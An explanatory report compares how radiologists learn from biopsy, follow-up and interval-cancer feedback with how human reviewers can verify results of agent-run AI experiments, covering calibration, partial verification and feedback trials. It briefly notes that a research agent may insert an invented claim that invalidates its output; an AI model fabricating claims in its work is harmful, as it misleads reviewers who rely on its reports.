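# Ground-truth feedback in radiology and slow verification of automated AI research results

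## What a judge needs in order to learn from mistakes

A radiologist reads medical images, such as X-rays, CT scans and mammograms, and signs a report on what they show. Other doctors then act on the report, for example by operating or sending the patient home. AI research has recently come to involve a similar decision. AI agents (language models that can plan a task, write and run code, and correct some of their own errors) now carry out experiments more or less from end to end, and a person has to decide whether anyone may rely on the result. In this report, that person is called the reviewer, and a study whose code, runs, analysis and write-up come largely from agents is called an agent-run experiment.

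The radiologist and the reviewer both judge material they did not produce, and both will sometimes be wrong, but they seem to find out about their errors differently. A biopsy or a later scan may show the radiologist that the report was mistaken, whereas the reviewer may learn of an error only when someone tries to replicate the result or build on it and it fails. The ground truth is the fact that settles the matter, such as whether a tumour was present or whether a research claim holds. People can learn from their mistakes only to the extent that they receive the ground truth, so the comparison between the two jobs depends on how often, how soon and how reliably they receive it.

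### How much research agents now do

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, estimates that in August the company's Claude models were leading 26% of the work it does to research and develop AI. The February figure was below 1%. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese outlet IT之家, describes how Anthropic made the estimate. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 task types. Claude then investigated how people and models carried out each type, and a separate Claude grader rated it on a six-step scale from no AI involvement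 to full autonomy. More than 90% of the work was rated at the level of collaboration or higher, and none at full autonomy. The 26% estimate deserves some caution because Claude models judged how much Claude contributed.

In November, OpenAI published a different measure in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which estimated how often agents finish, without help, the tasks its researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October; for tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed what they delegated over those months, as The Rundown AI pointed out, so better models and better choices of task could both have contributed to the rise. The rate also varied widely by type of task. EconoTimes, in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), gave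 OpenAI's figures as 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models.

The volume of agents' work matters to a reviewer at least as much as its success rate. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), found that agents in its research organisation ran for fewer hours than its people worked before June 2026, but for 3.1 times as many by mid-August. At Anthropic, the ratio for interactive agents had reached 6 to 1 by August. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) concluded that human attention had become the bottleneck, since even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist quoted in Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), expects scientists to begin the day by reviewing the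 experiments their agents ran overnight.

### Valid cues and the chance to learn them

Years of experience do not by themselves make someone good at a job, and psychologists have long disagreed about when experience does lead to skill. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying failures of intuitive judgement in experiments, while Gary Klein spent much of his studying fire commanders and other professionals whose quick judgements were often excellent. Kahneman and Klein (2009) tried to map their disagreement in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* and found that they mostly agreed.

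They settled on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must offer valid cues, which are observable signs with a stable relation to the true state of things or to later outcomes. The person must also have an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some of them could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, and a few of the signs they used were not yet in the medical literature. A stock trader fails the first condition, because if public information predicted the price of a share, the price would already reflect it. Firefighters in a burning skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding fail the second, because they have had no chance to practise on such fires. Valid cues can be uncertain.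 Poker counts as a high-validity environment because good players make favourable bets, even though they still lose many hands.

Kahneman and Klein place medicine among the environments of fairly high validity, and a scan plainly carries information about whether a tumour is there. An agent-run experiment probably meets this first condition too, at least in large part. A bug, or test data that slipped into the training set, will often leave marks in the trace (the record of the agent's actions, code, outputs and intermediate results) that someone who knew them could find. If that is right, the two jobs differ mainly in the second condition, the opportunity to learn. They may also differ in how stable their material is. James Shanteau, whose 1992 review of professions Kahneman and Klein draw on, listed static rather than changing material among the things that favour expertise. Tumours look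 much as they did ten years ago, but an agent's typical mistakes may change with the next model.

Shanteau's review is also evidence against treating either job as a single skill. He found real expertise in livestock judges, photo interpreters and test pilots, and poor performance in court judges, stockbrokers and clinical psychologists, but nurses, physicians and auditors were in both groups. An auditor may be expert with hard data such as accounts receivable and much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. A reviewer could similarly become very good at spotting broken code, where the consequences show quickly, but stay poor at judging whether a working experiment supports the conclusion drawn from it.

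This applies to research reviewers too, although approving a single result may be deliberate work, with time to read the code and run it again. A reviewer who cannot read everything the agents produce has to decide which results to read closely and which to approve without a close reading, and that decision will rest largely on a quick impression. Kahneman and Klein also warn that people who supervise automatic procedures tend to become passive and less vigilant.

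The impression will also come with a feeling of confidence, which is a poor guide to accuracy. People can't tell from the inside whether a judgement comes from experience or is a lucky or lazy guess. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends much more on the internal consistency of the evidence than on its quality, so people are too sure of judgements based on evidence that is "both redundant and flimsy". This should worry reviewers in particular, because when one agent writes the code, the plots and the conclusion, they can all be consistent with each other and still be wrong. Vivek Natarajan, who works on a research agent at Google DeepMind, observes that a single invented claim on page 10 can invalidate an entire output.

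Some environments teach the wrong lesson. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called them wicked. His best example, which he took from the physician Lewis Thomas, is an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and he did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected the people he had picked out. When they fell ill, his judgement seemed to be confirmed, and each success must have made him surer. His feedback misled him even though it was good by most standards, since he examined every patient he suspected and the outcome was clear.

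### Calibration and the Brier score

If the feeling of confidence is unreliable, one remedy is to write confidence down as a number and compare it with what happens. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of judgements that prove right. For example, about 80% of the claims that a well-calibrated reviewer is 80% confident in turn out to be true.

Sensitivity differs from calibration. It is the share of real problems, whether cancers or research errors, that a judge detects. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 people who come for screening have cancer. A radiologist who put the chance at 1% for everyone would be perfectly calibrated but would find no cancers. A second radiologist who flagged 100 people, including all 10 with cancer, and claimed 90% confidence each time would have 100% sensitivity but very poor calibration, because only 10% of the people flagged have the disease.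 Screening requires both, because patients need their cancers found and doctors deciding on surgery need reliable probabilities.

The usual measure for stated probabilities is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a single judgement it is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability that the claim holds, and o is 1 if it does hold and 0 if it does not. The score for a set of judgements is the average, and lower is better. Take a reviewer who gives 90% confidence to each of 100 claims, of which 70 hold. Each of the 70 contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each of the 30 failures contributes (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The average is (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.25. Had the reviewer said 70% every time, the contributions would have been 0.09 and 0.49, and the average 0.21. Someone who knew nothing at all and answered 50% to every claim would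 also have scored 0.25, so overconfidence cost this reviewer everything there was to gain from knowing that most of the claims were sound.

When a judge states the same probability p for every claim and a share f of them hold, the average score equals (p − f)² + f(1 − f). For the overconfident reviewer that is 0.04 + 0.21. The first term measures miscalibration and is zero when p equals f. The second term doesn't depend on p, so the reviewer can reduce it only by telling good claims from bad and giving them different probabilities. Suppose the reviewer now gives 90% to 60 of the 100 claims, of which 54 hold, and 40% to the other 40, of which 16 hold. The total that hold is still 70, and calibration is again perfect. Calibration alone lowers the score from 0.25 to 0.21, and also distinguishing between claims in this way lowers it to 0.15.

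All of this presupposes that somebody knows o.

### Four properties of a feedback channel

A feedback channel is any way a judge can learn whether an earlier judgement was right, such as a biopsy or a failed replication. How much a judge can learn from a channel depends on its coverage, delay and accuracy, and on whether the result reaches the person who made the judgement.

Coverage is the share of judgements that anyone checks. Low coverage makes calibration hard to measure, even when the checked judgements are a random sample. If all 100 of a reviewer's claims are tested and 30 fail, its accuracy is clearly not 90%. If only ten of them are tested and three fail, the evidence is much weaker, because a reviewer who is right 90% of the time would do that badly or worse about 7% of the time. The tested claims are also seldom a random sample. OpenAI's September report gives success rates only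 for tasks where its classifier could find a ground-truth outcome, and it leaves out sessions with uncertain outcomes, which may well have gone worse than the rest. IT之家 reported that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring marks roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further examination, and that only about 50 of them, those with the highest priority, go to a person. That system looks for dangerous conduct, not mistaken science, but a research reviewer faces the same disproportion between what agents produce and what people can examine.

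Delay is the time between making a judgement and learning whether it was right. A reviewer who approves five results a week and learns after six months that the first was wrong will by then have approved about 130 more, with whatever bad habit caused the mistake. The reviewer will also remember less clearly why the result looked convincing. Kahneman and Klein partly blame delayed feedback for overconfidence among finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts, who get ample feedback on short-term judgements but only late, rare and ambiguous feedback on their long-term failures.

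Accuracy is how often the check gets the answer right. Even random errors in the check can make a good judge look less accurate. Suppose a reviewer states 90% confidence in each claim and is right about exactly 90% of them, but the check gives the wrong verdict one time in ten. The reviewer will appear to be right 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and may correct for overconfidence that isn't there. Errors that favour the judge's own opinion do more harm, as on the typhoid ward. A reviewer who asks an agent to confirm its own experimental finding runs a similar risk, because whatever misled the agent the first time may mislead it again.

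The last property is easy to overlook, because a result can exist without reaching the person who made the judgment. The surgeon may learn what the lump was while the radiologist who described it never does, and a team that fails to build on a result may drop it without telling the reviewer who approved it. Even a judge who receives feedback may not learn from it. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt that he could predict how each would do. The training school sent back statistics showing that the assessments had almost no validity, yet he still felt confident about each new candidate. The feedback was accurate, but it covered the candidates as a group, and he continued to judge them one at a time.

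### The disagreement

One view is that radiology and the review of agent-run research differ in kind because radiologists have ground truth, such as tissue under a microscope or a tumour that has grown by the next scan. Reviewers of agent-run research have little comparable evidence, and the shortage is getting worse. Google DeepMind says agents make conjectures easy to produce, while refuting them remains slow and laborious. *Position: The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, argues that scientific output was already outgrowing people's ability to check it before agents arrived. It adds that earlier safeguards such as peer review assumed human contributors, whom others could question and sanction.

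The opposing view is that both kinds of judge have only partial ground truth. Doctors biopsy people whose scans looked suspicious, but they may never test people whose scans the radiologist reported as clear, and the missed cancers are in this second group. AI research takes place largely inside computers, where some checks are quick, and anyone can rerun an agent's code. DeepMind describes mathematics and computer science as the major exceptions to slow validation, since a computer can verify a formal proof without ambiguity.

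How far the second view holds depends on what fast checks can settle. Rerunning the code shows whether the same number comes out, but not whether the number means what the write-up claims, or whether a training method that helped one small model will help a large one. The second view depends just as much on how many clear scans are ever followed by a later test, and on whether the radiologist who signed the report hears the result. If expertise is as fractionated as Kahneman and Klein believe, with professionals skilled at some of their tasks and not others, the main difference in feedback may be between tasks rather than between the two professions. A radiologist's feedback on a suspicious lump could differ more from their feedback on a clear scan than from any feedback a reviewer gets.

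## Biopsy, pathology and follow-up imaging

Breast screening has some of the best-organised feedback in radiology. In BreastScreen Australia, the national programme for women aged 50 to 74, two radiologists read each mammogram without knowing each other's verdict. If both find it suspicious, the programme recalls the woman for further tests. If they disagree, a third radiologist decides. A recalled woman goes to an assessment clinic for more images. If those still look suspicious, she has a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a small piece of tissue, often through a needle, and a pathologist examines it under a microscope and reports whether it is cancer.

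The radiologists who read the mammogram may have had no part in any of this. For *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists*, Tavakoli Taba, Hossain and colleagues (2017) interviewed 17 breast radiologists, most of whom read for BreastScreen, and asked, among other things, how they learn the outcomes of their cases. BreastScreen sends its radiologists the results of all its clinics' biopsies once a month. Every three months, each radiologist also receives a personal report with the number of mammograms they read, their recall rate, and the cancers they found and missed.

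The monthly list adds at most about a month to the time the clinic and laboratory need, so radiologists usually learn of a false alarm within weeks. Those who also work in the weekly assessment clinics can find out sooner, because they meet the recalled women and see the new images. Some radiologists attend weekly or monthly hospital meetings where pathologists show slides from recent biopsies and explain why a lesion looked as it did. Attendance is voluntary, and some radiologists lack the time to go. New BreastScreen readers get the closest attention, because they must first read 2,000 mammograms in parallel with the regular readers while a senior colleague reviews their missed cancers and unnecessary recalls with them.

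The 17 radiologists were volunteers at a conference and probably cared more about feedback than most of their colleagues. Still, the feedback channel they described is fairly quick, is fairly accurate, and reaches the person who made the judgement, though it is weak on coverage, the fourth property that matters.

### Partial verification

Data from the Dutch screening programme, which invites women aged 50 to 74 every two years, make it easiest to see how much of a screening radiologist's work biopsies cover. *Applying the “positive predictive value–recall diagram” to monitor performance* (Geertse, Tetteroo and colleagues, 2025) gives yearly counts for 12 groups of Dutch radiologists. In 2019, they read 559,223 mammograms of women who had attended before. They recalled 10,824 women, and further tests found cancer in 3,759.

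| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 3,759 | 7,065 | 10,824 |
| Not recalled | unknown | unknown | 548,399 |

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of recalled women who have cancer. Here it is 3,759 / 10,824, or about 35%, so nearly two in three recalls were false alarms. Among women attending for the first time, who have no earlier mammogram for comparison, the PPV was only 14% (657 cancers in 4,721 recalls). Each of these groups of radiologists can therefore learn from a large number of cases how often its suspicions are correct.

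The second row of the table holds 98% of the readings, and the women in it went home without further tests. Statisticians call this partial verification, meaning that only some judgements, usually the positive ones, are checked against ground truth. Doctors have good reason not to do biopsies on half a million women whose mammograms looked normal, but this limits what the programme can know about its radiologists. The PPV can be calculated from the first row alone, but sensitivity also depends on the missed cancers, which are all in the second row. With 500 missed cancers, the sensitivity would be 3,759 / 4,259, or 88%, and with 2,000 it would be 65%. The PPV would be 35% in both cases. A programme that counted only the women it had tested further would calculate a sensitivity of 100%, because its radiologists would have flagged every cancer it knew of.

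Dutch auditors visit each group about every three years and plot its PPV, recall rate and number of cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms in a single diagram. None of these directly measures missed cancers. A low detection rate may mean that the group is missing cancers or that fewer of the women had cancer.

The same asymmetry can distort what an individual learns. A radiologist who recalls too many women sees many false alarms on the monthly list, while one who recalls too few sees a short list with a high PPV. A reviewer who approves an agent-run experiment is in much the same position as a radiologist who reports a mammogram as clear, because neither decision leads to further testing.

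### Interval cancers and the next round

A cancer missed at screening may cause symptoms and be diagnosed before the woman's next appointment, in which case doctors call it an interval cancer. Otherwise, it may go unnoticed until her next mammogram, two or three years after the first, depending on the country.

Some interval cancers were missed at screening, while others grew from nothing visible to a noticeable lump between two appointments. Radiologists tell them apart by reviewing the earlier mammogram, which Britain's National Health Service requires its screening radiologists to do. Cox and Powell (2014), in *Audit and root-cause analysis of classification 2 and 3 interval cancers*, report on one service in the Birmingham area that screened 93,296 women over three years and had 220 interval cancers, or about 2.4 per 1,000 women. On review, 52 of the 220 earlier mammograms, just under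 a quarter, looked uncertain or suspicious. Those 52 cancers most often appeared 12 to 24 months after the screening, so the radiologists could not have learned of a typical miss in less than a year.

Feedback takes longer still for cancers found at the next screening round. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* (Hovda, Tsuruda and colleagues, 2020) covers 1,225 cancers found by the Norwegian screening programme. Panels of five radiologists reviewed the mammograms from the previous round, two years earlier. In 46% of cases, the earlier mammogram showed nothing where the tumour later appeared. In 32%, it showed minor or non-specific signs that did not necessarily call for a recall. In 22%, the panel saw an obvious finding and judged that the radiologists should have recalled the woman. The panels met in 2016 and 2017, when the most recent of the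 earlier mammograms were nearly three years old and others were much older.

These 22% make sensitivity hard to measure. The women were not diagnosed with cancer between the first negative reading and the next round, so the usual statistics count that reading as correct. When the programme found the tumour two years later, it counted the detection as a success. If the Norwegian share held for the Dutch cancers of 2019, roughly 800 of the 3,759 would have been visible one round earlier. This is a rough guess because it applies one country's share to another, but it suggests that the number of interval cancers understates how much radiologists miss.

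On the other hand, the 22% may well be too high because of hindsight. The panels knew that each woman had cancer and where to look, because they had the later mammogram showing the tumour, any ultrasound and MRI images, and the pathology report. The radiologist who first read the earlier mammogram was working through a long series in which fewer than one woman in a hundred had cancer, and a faint shadow that is obvious to someone who knows the diagnosis looks much like the harmless shadows in many other breasts. Hovda and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of information given to reviewers affects the result, and conclude that a visible finding on an earlier mammogram does not necessarily mean that screening failed.

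There is some evidence that the panels' groups reflect a real difference between the tumours. Among the invasive cancers, 30% of those with nothing visible on the earlier mammogram were of the most aggressive grade, against 14% of those that the panels called missed. This difference would be expected if many of the cancers with nothing visible had grown quickly and were not yet present at the earlier mammogram. It doesn't show whether a careful radiologist without the benefit of hindsight would have recalled the women whose cancers were called missed. To find out, new readers would have to examine the old mammograms mixed with those of healthy women, without knowing which were which.

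Feedback on misses is late and less accurate than feedback on false alarms. A benign biopsy after a recall shows fairly clearly that the recall was a false alarm, but the review of an interval cancer relies on a reviewer's opinion of what a colleague should have seen.

### Waiting for the missed cancers

Even researchers with a large trial and full access to cancer registries have to wait for this kind of evidence. In one group of the Swedish MASAI trial, AI software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

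The researchers could quickly count the cancers found at screening. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives interim detection rates for the trial's first 80,033 women of 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. But a method that finds more cancers does not necessarily miss fewer dangerous ones, because some of the extra cancers may be slow-growing tumours that would have done no harm for years. To find out whether AI missed fewer dangerous cancers, the researchers had to count the interval cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published those results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Women joined the trial between April 2021 and December 2022, so the results came almost five years after the first mammogram and three years after the last. Two of those years were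 unavoidable because interval cancers take time to appear.

The trial had 105,934 participants, but the comparison of interval cancer rates depended on the roughly 175 women who had one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group (about 82 women) and 1.76 in the other group (about 93), a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the AI method if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher, and 1.18 is just inside that limit. They could therefore conclude that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse at avoiding interval cancers, but not that it was better. Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI, at 80.5% against 73.8%. Part of that difference comes from the additional cancers found at screening, which raise sensitivity even if the number of missed cancers stays the same.

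The 73.8% means that two radiologists reading every mammogram without AI missed about a quarter of the cancers that became known within two years. Other countries have similar figures. In Denmark, *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* found a sensitivity of 73.9% for the programme's combined reading and 63.7% for the first radiologist alone, based on 24 months of follow-up after each mammogram. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the German programme detected between 69.9% and 71.7% of cancers.

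Figures like these can be used to estimate how much feedback a single radiologist gets. Hovda and colleagues reported a median of 4,492 mammograms a year for Norwegian screening radiologists. At the Swedish rate of 1.76 per 1,000, about eight of those women would later have an interval cancer. If reviewers found something suspicious on just under a quarter of the earlier mammograms, as they did in Birmingham, the radiologist would have about two arguable misses a year. Each would be shared with a second reader, and most would be more than a year old. The estimate is crude because it combines figures from three countries, but two cases a year are too few for anyone to calibrate their judgement of clear mammograms. The same radiologist, recalling women at the Dutch rate, would hear about more than 50 false alarms a year.

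A more sensitive test can shorten the wait. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports on another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, in which AI software picked out 1,315 women whose mammograms radiologists had read as negative but whose risk of cancer seemed high. Only some of them were offered an MRI scan. Over 27 months, cancers that had escaped early detection (interval cancers, invasive tumours over 15 mm and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes) occurred in 26.1 per 1,000 women without the MRI and 4.8 per 1,000 with it. The purpose was to treat cancers earlier, but the MRI also resolves some of the unknowns in the second row of the Dutch table without waiting for symptoms. Because the software selects women at high risk, these results can't be applied directly to the rest of the row. To estimate its total misses this way, a programme would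 also have to scan a random sample of women at ordinary risk, and the sample would need to be very large to find even a few cancers.

### Kahneman's view, and radiology outside screening

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman contrasted radiologists with anaesthesiologists, who soon see the effects of what they do. He wrote that radiologists get little information about whether their diagnoses were accurate or about any disease they missed, so they have less chance of developing reliable intuitions.

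Kahneman's remark is half right for breast screening. Radiologists in a programme like the Australian one learn how their recalls turned out, so the remark does not fit that part of their work, but it fits the missed cancers very well. It also fits most radiology outside breast screening, where a radiologist may read an abdominal CT scan, send off the report and never hear of the patient again.

Follow-up imaging, in which a patient is scanned again after a few months to see whether something has grown, fills only part of the gap. *Identifying Imaging Follow-Up in Radiology Reports* (2025) cites earlier research in which 19.9% of radiology reports recommended follow-up and more than a third of the recommended examinations were never done. Of 1,000 reports, then, perhaps 130 at most would lead to a completed follow-up. Departments usually do not track these recommendations and may not know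 whether anyone ordered the scan. In a survey covered by Health Imaging's *Radiologists, nonphysicians both say PCPs and referrers responsible for incidental findings follow-ups*, 66% of radiologists said that their practice did not track whether patients completed follow-up imaging or biopsies for incidental findings, which are things a radiologist notices on a scan done for another reason. When the second scan does take place, a different radiologist may read it.

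Many patients outside breast care also have pathology results, but these are hard to connect with the right scan. Breast radiologists are expected to compare every biopsy result with the images and decide whether the two are consistent, but radiologists in other specialties have no such duty. A New York University team quoted in Radiology Business, a trade publication, called the practice elsewhere "haphazardly performed", because radiologists mostly have to look up the results in the patient's medical record or ask the treating doctor. Many intend to do this for an interesting case but run out of time.

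Several hospitals have tried to automate the job. *Keeping Abreast of Breast Imagers* (Kelahan, Kalaria and Filice, 2016) describes software that each night collects new pathology reports on patients who had a scan in the previous 60 days. It labels each pathology report and the radiology report from the scan with anatomical terms from RadLex, a standard vocabulary for radiology, and picks the two terms that occur most often in the pathology report. If either term also appears in the radiology report, the software shows the radiologist the two reports side by side. The radiologist marks the pair as concordant (the tissue is what the scan suggested), discordant (it is not) or irrelevant.

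In a review of 576 pairs of reports, the method found 60% of the true matches and rejected 93% of the false ones. It often missed matches because of gaps in its vocabulary. RadLex contained "pleura" but not "pleural", so the software failed to link fluid samples from around the lungs with chest scans. It also failed to associate renal biopsies with the kidney. An early version wrongly matched a small-bowel biopsy with an ultrasound of the patient's leg because the ultrasound report mentioned a bowel transplant in the patient's history.

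In *Automated Radiology-Pathology Module Correlation Using a Novel Report Matching Algorithm*, Dane, Doshi and colleagues at New York University matched radiology reports with pathology reports, using rules that an experienced radiologist had written for each organ system. Of 8,999 pairs, 88.3% were appropriate, meaning that the tissue came from a part of the body shown in the scan. This figure doesn't measure how often the radiologists' diagnoses were right, although "88.3% correlation" could easily be mistaken for that.

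A smaller test at the same university, also reported by Radiology Business, shows more clearly what such a system can add. Five abdominal radiologists reviewed the pathology results that the software had sent them between August 2017 and June 2018 and marked 234 as discordant, about one a week for each radiologist. For more than 70% of these, they said they would not have followed up without the alert. They looked at the images again in over 93% of cases and called 88% a learning opportunity, but they thought only about 39% would definitely or probably affect how they read later scans.

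Those five had agreed to take part in a study, and radiologists seem to use these tools less in ordinary practice. *Software eases clinical follow-up for radiologists* (Ridley) describes a system at Rhode Island Hospital that let radiologists request the outcome of any case by typing three characters at the end of a report. The system worked well, and 90% of its emails were relevant. But in the month the researchers examined, only 265 reports were marked, and radiologists had requested the follow-up themselves in just 100 of them. Radiologists also tend to ask about cases that puzzled them, so the mistakes they make confidently are the least likely to be marked.

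A larger system at Northwell Health, a hospital network in New York that does over 2.5 million imaging studies a year, automatically sends radiologists a weekly email with new pathology results for scans they have recently read. By March 2025, according to Ahmed, Barish and colleagues (2025) in *RadPath*, 162 users had reviewed 17,518 cases and marked 214 as discordant, though the same abstract's conclusion gives the number of cases as "over 6,400". Even the higher figure is only about 108 cases per user over the life of the system. Most scans never lead to a biopsy, so the system has no pathology results to send for them, and the case counts can't be used to calculate a participation rate.

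Someone also has to decide whether the two reports agree. Language models can help, at least for breast biopsies. *Performance of ChatGPT-4o in Determining Radiology–Pathology Concordance and Management Recommendations* found the model about as good at this as specialist radiologists. That could make the comparison practical for specialties that now skip it.

### Pathology as a judgement

The pathologist's report, which has served as the ground truth so far, is also an opinion about an image. The pathologist examines a slide under a microscope, and other pathologists may disagree about what it shows.

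In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (2015), Joann Elmore and colleagues asked 115 American pathologists to diagnose 60 breast biopsies each, from one slide per case, and compared their answers with the consensus of three experts. The pathologists agreed with the experts 75% of the time overall. Agreement was 96% for invasive cancer and 87% for harmless tissue. It was 84% for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts, and 48% for atypia, in which cells look abnormal but do not amount to cancer. When the experts first read the slides independently, all three gave the same diagnosis in only 75% of cases, and they settled the rest by discussion.

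The test understated how well pathologists do in daily practice, because the researchers deliberately included many borderline cases. In a 2016 follow-up, Elmore and colleagues adjusted the results to the mix of biopsies that American women have, and estimated that the expert panel would confirm about 92% of diagnoses. Borderline cases are still difficult. When Jackson and colleagues (2017) had 49 of the pathologists read the same slides again at least nine months later, the pathologists repeated their own earlier diagnosis of atypia only 53% of the time.

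This matters less for radiologists than the overall 75% suggests. A radiologist who recalls a woman with an invasive tumour will almost always get the correct diagnosis back. Diagnoses are less reliable at the border between atypia and DCIS, and the Dutch figures count DCIS as cancer. Whether a recall for a small cluster of calcifications counts as a success or a false alarm may therefore depend on which pathologist read the slide.

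A biopsy can also mislead when the pathologist reads it correctly, because the needle may have missed the tumour. *Improving Patient Care through Radiology-Pathology Concordance Review* (2022), from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, looked at 926 cases in which doctors had taken biopsies because of suspicious images. In 104 of them the pathology report did not fit the images, typically because it was benign or inconclusive where the scan had suggested cancer. Of these 104 patients, 59 turned out to have cancer. A radiologist who accepted the first report would have counted those 59 suspicions as false alarms and might have been slower to report later suspicions.

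## What feedback has changed in radiologists' performance

A radiologist could receive every biopsy result and still read scans the same way. If this is usual, radiologists' skill must come from something else, and reviewers of AI research lose little by having less ground-truth feedback. Most of the evidence on whether feedback improves radiologists' judgement comes, again, from breast screening.

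### Advice from the Dutch auditors

The auditors who visit each group of Dutch screening radiologists also tell it what to change. Geertse and colleagues tracked the results of this advice in 12 groups, using screening data from 2010 to 2019. The 42 audits led to 37 recommendations, all about the recall rate and most of them to lower it. For 24 of the 37, the researchers had results from at least one later year. The recall rate was in line with the advice in 17 of the 24, including two where the auditors had advised keeping it steady. In 11 of the 17, the group met the national target after a year.

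Groups responded very differently to the auditors' advice. One group recalled 11.1% of first-time attenders in 2013. In 2015 the auditors strongly advised it to recall fewer, and by 2016 its rate was just over 6%. They asked for a further cut in 2018, but the rate in 2019 was the same as in 2016. In January 2016 the auditors advised a second group, whose most recent rate was 6.0%, to lower it, but by 2017 it had risen to 9.1%.

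The study had no comparison group, and Geertse and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of an audit from other influences. One is chance, since a group receives advice because its recall rate has been unusual, and unusual rates tend to move back towards the average anyway. The programme also raised the highest acceptable recall rate for first-time attenders from 3.5% to 5% in July 2016. All five groups that met the target for these women did so following audits held after the change, while none of the seven earlier recommendations that could be assessed had led to success.

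A group can lower its recall rate without improving its judgement, by demanding stronger signs of cancer before it recalls anyone, but it will then miss more cancers. The national figures, however, suggest that radiologists got better at choosing whom to recall. Among women who had attended before, the median group's recall rate barely changed between 2013 and 2019 (1.9% to 1.8%), while its PPV rose from 31% to 37% and its detection rate from 6.4 to 6.8 cancers per 1,000 women. The audits may explain little of this improvement, because radiologists were also gaining experience with digital mammograms, which had fully replaced film only in 2010.

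Geertse and colleagues suspect that the feedback was too infrequent and too indirect. Radiologists received it roughly every three years, and it described the group rather than individual members. It indicated whether they should raise or lower their recall rate, but not how to do so.

### Randomised trials

Across medicine, clinicians who receive figures on their own practice tend to change it a little. EMPHN, an Australian primary care organisation, reports in *Rebuilding A&F in general practice* (2026) that a 2025 Cochrane review of 292 randomised trials found an average improvement of 6.2 percentage points. The effects vary widely, however. In an earlier Cochrane review of 140 trials, described in *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods*, a quarter of the interventions had no effect or a negative one. OHRI, an Ottawa research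 institute whose members worked on the newer review, says that feedback should go to individuals rather than whole teams, which fits the suspicion about the Dutch audits.

These averages may be too optimistic for radiology, because the trials in the newer review most often concerned prescribing or ordering tests. Doctors who learn that they prescribe too many antibiotics can simply prescribe fewer, but radiologists who learn that they miss too many cancers still have to work out what the missed cancers look like.

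*Impact of an Educational Intervention Designed to Reduce Unnecessary Recall* (Carney, Abraham and colleagues, 2012) reports a randomised trial of individual feedback for American radiologists. An online programme showed each radiologist their own sensitivity, recall rate, PPV and cancer detection rate beside those of their peers and national benchmarks. It also showed how rare cancer was among their own patients and covered whether fear of lawsuits was making them recall too many women. The programme took about an hour, and the control group received it later. The researchers then looked at recall rates in the radiologists' clinical work over the following months.

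The training showed no benefit. After adjustment for differences between the radiologists and their patients, the odds that a woman would be recalled had risen 12% more in the trained group than among the controls, the opposite of the intended effect, though the result was compatible with no difference (95% confidence interval 0 to 27%). Even radiologists who had set themselves realistic goals for lowering their recall rate did no better. The trial was too small to rule out a modest improvement. Only 41 of the 196 eligible radiologists completed the programme, and 32 of those had the data needed for the analysis. Such low uptake would also limit how much feedback could help in practice.

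In *Educational interventions to improve screening mammography interpretation*, Geller, Bogart and colleagues (2014) tried teaching with individual cases instead of statistics. They randomly assigned radiologists to a self-paced course on DVD, a one-day seminar with experts, or a control group, and 102 completed the trial. Both courses used 40 mammograms, 18 of them with cancer, showing the kinds of findings radiologists had often missed or misread in an earlier test. Radiologists using the DVD judged each case, marked the suspicious spot, learned immediately whether they were correct, and read a short explanation. Everyone read a new set of 110 mammograms, 15 of them with cancer, usually three to nine months later.

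The DVD group improved significantly more than the controls in PPV, with odds 1.81 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 3.23). It also agreed more often with an expert panel about which women to recall. Its sensitivity to actual cancers rose from 66% to 70% while the controls' barely changed, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The seminar group raised more false alarms than the controls.

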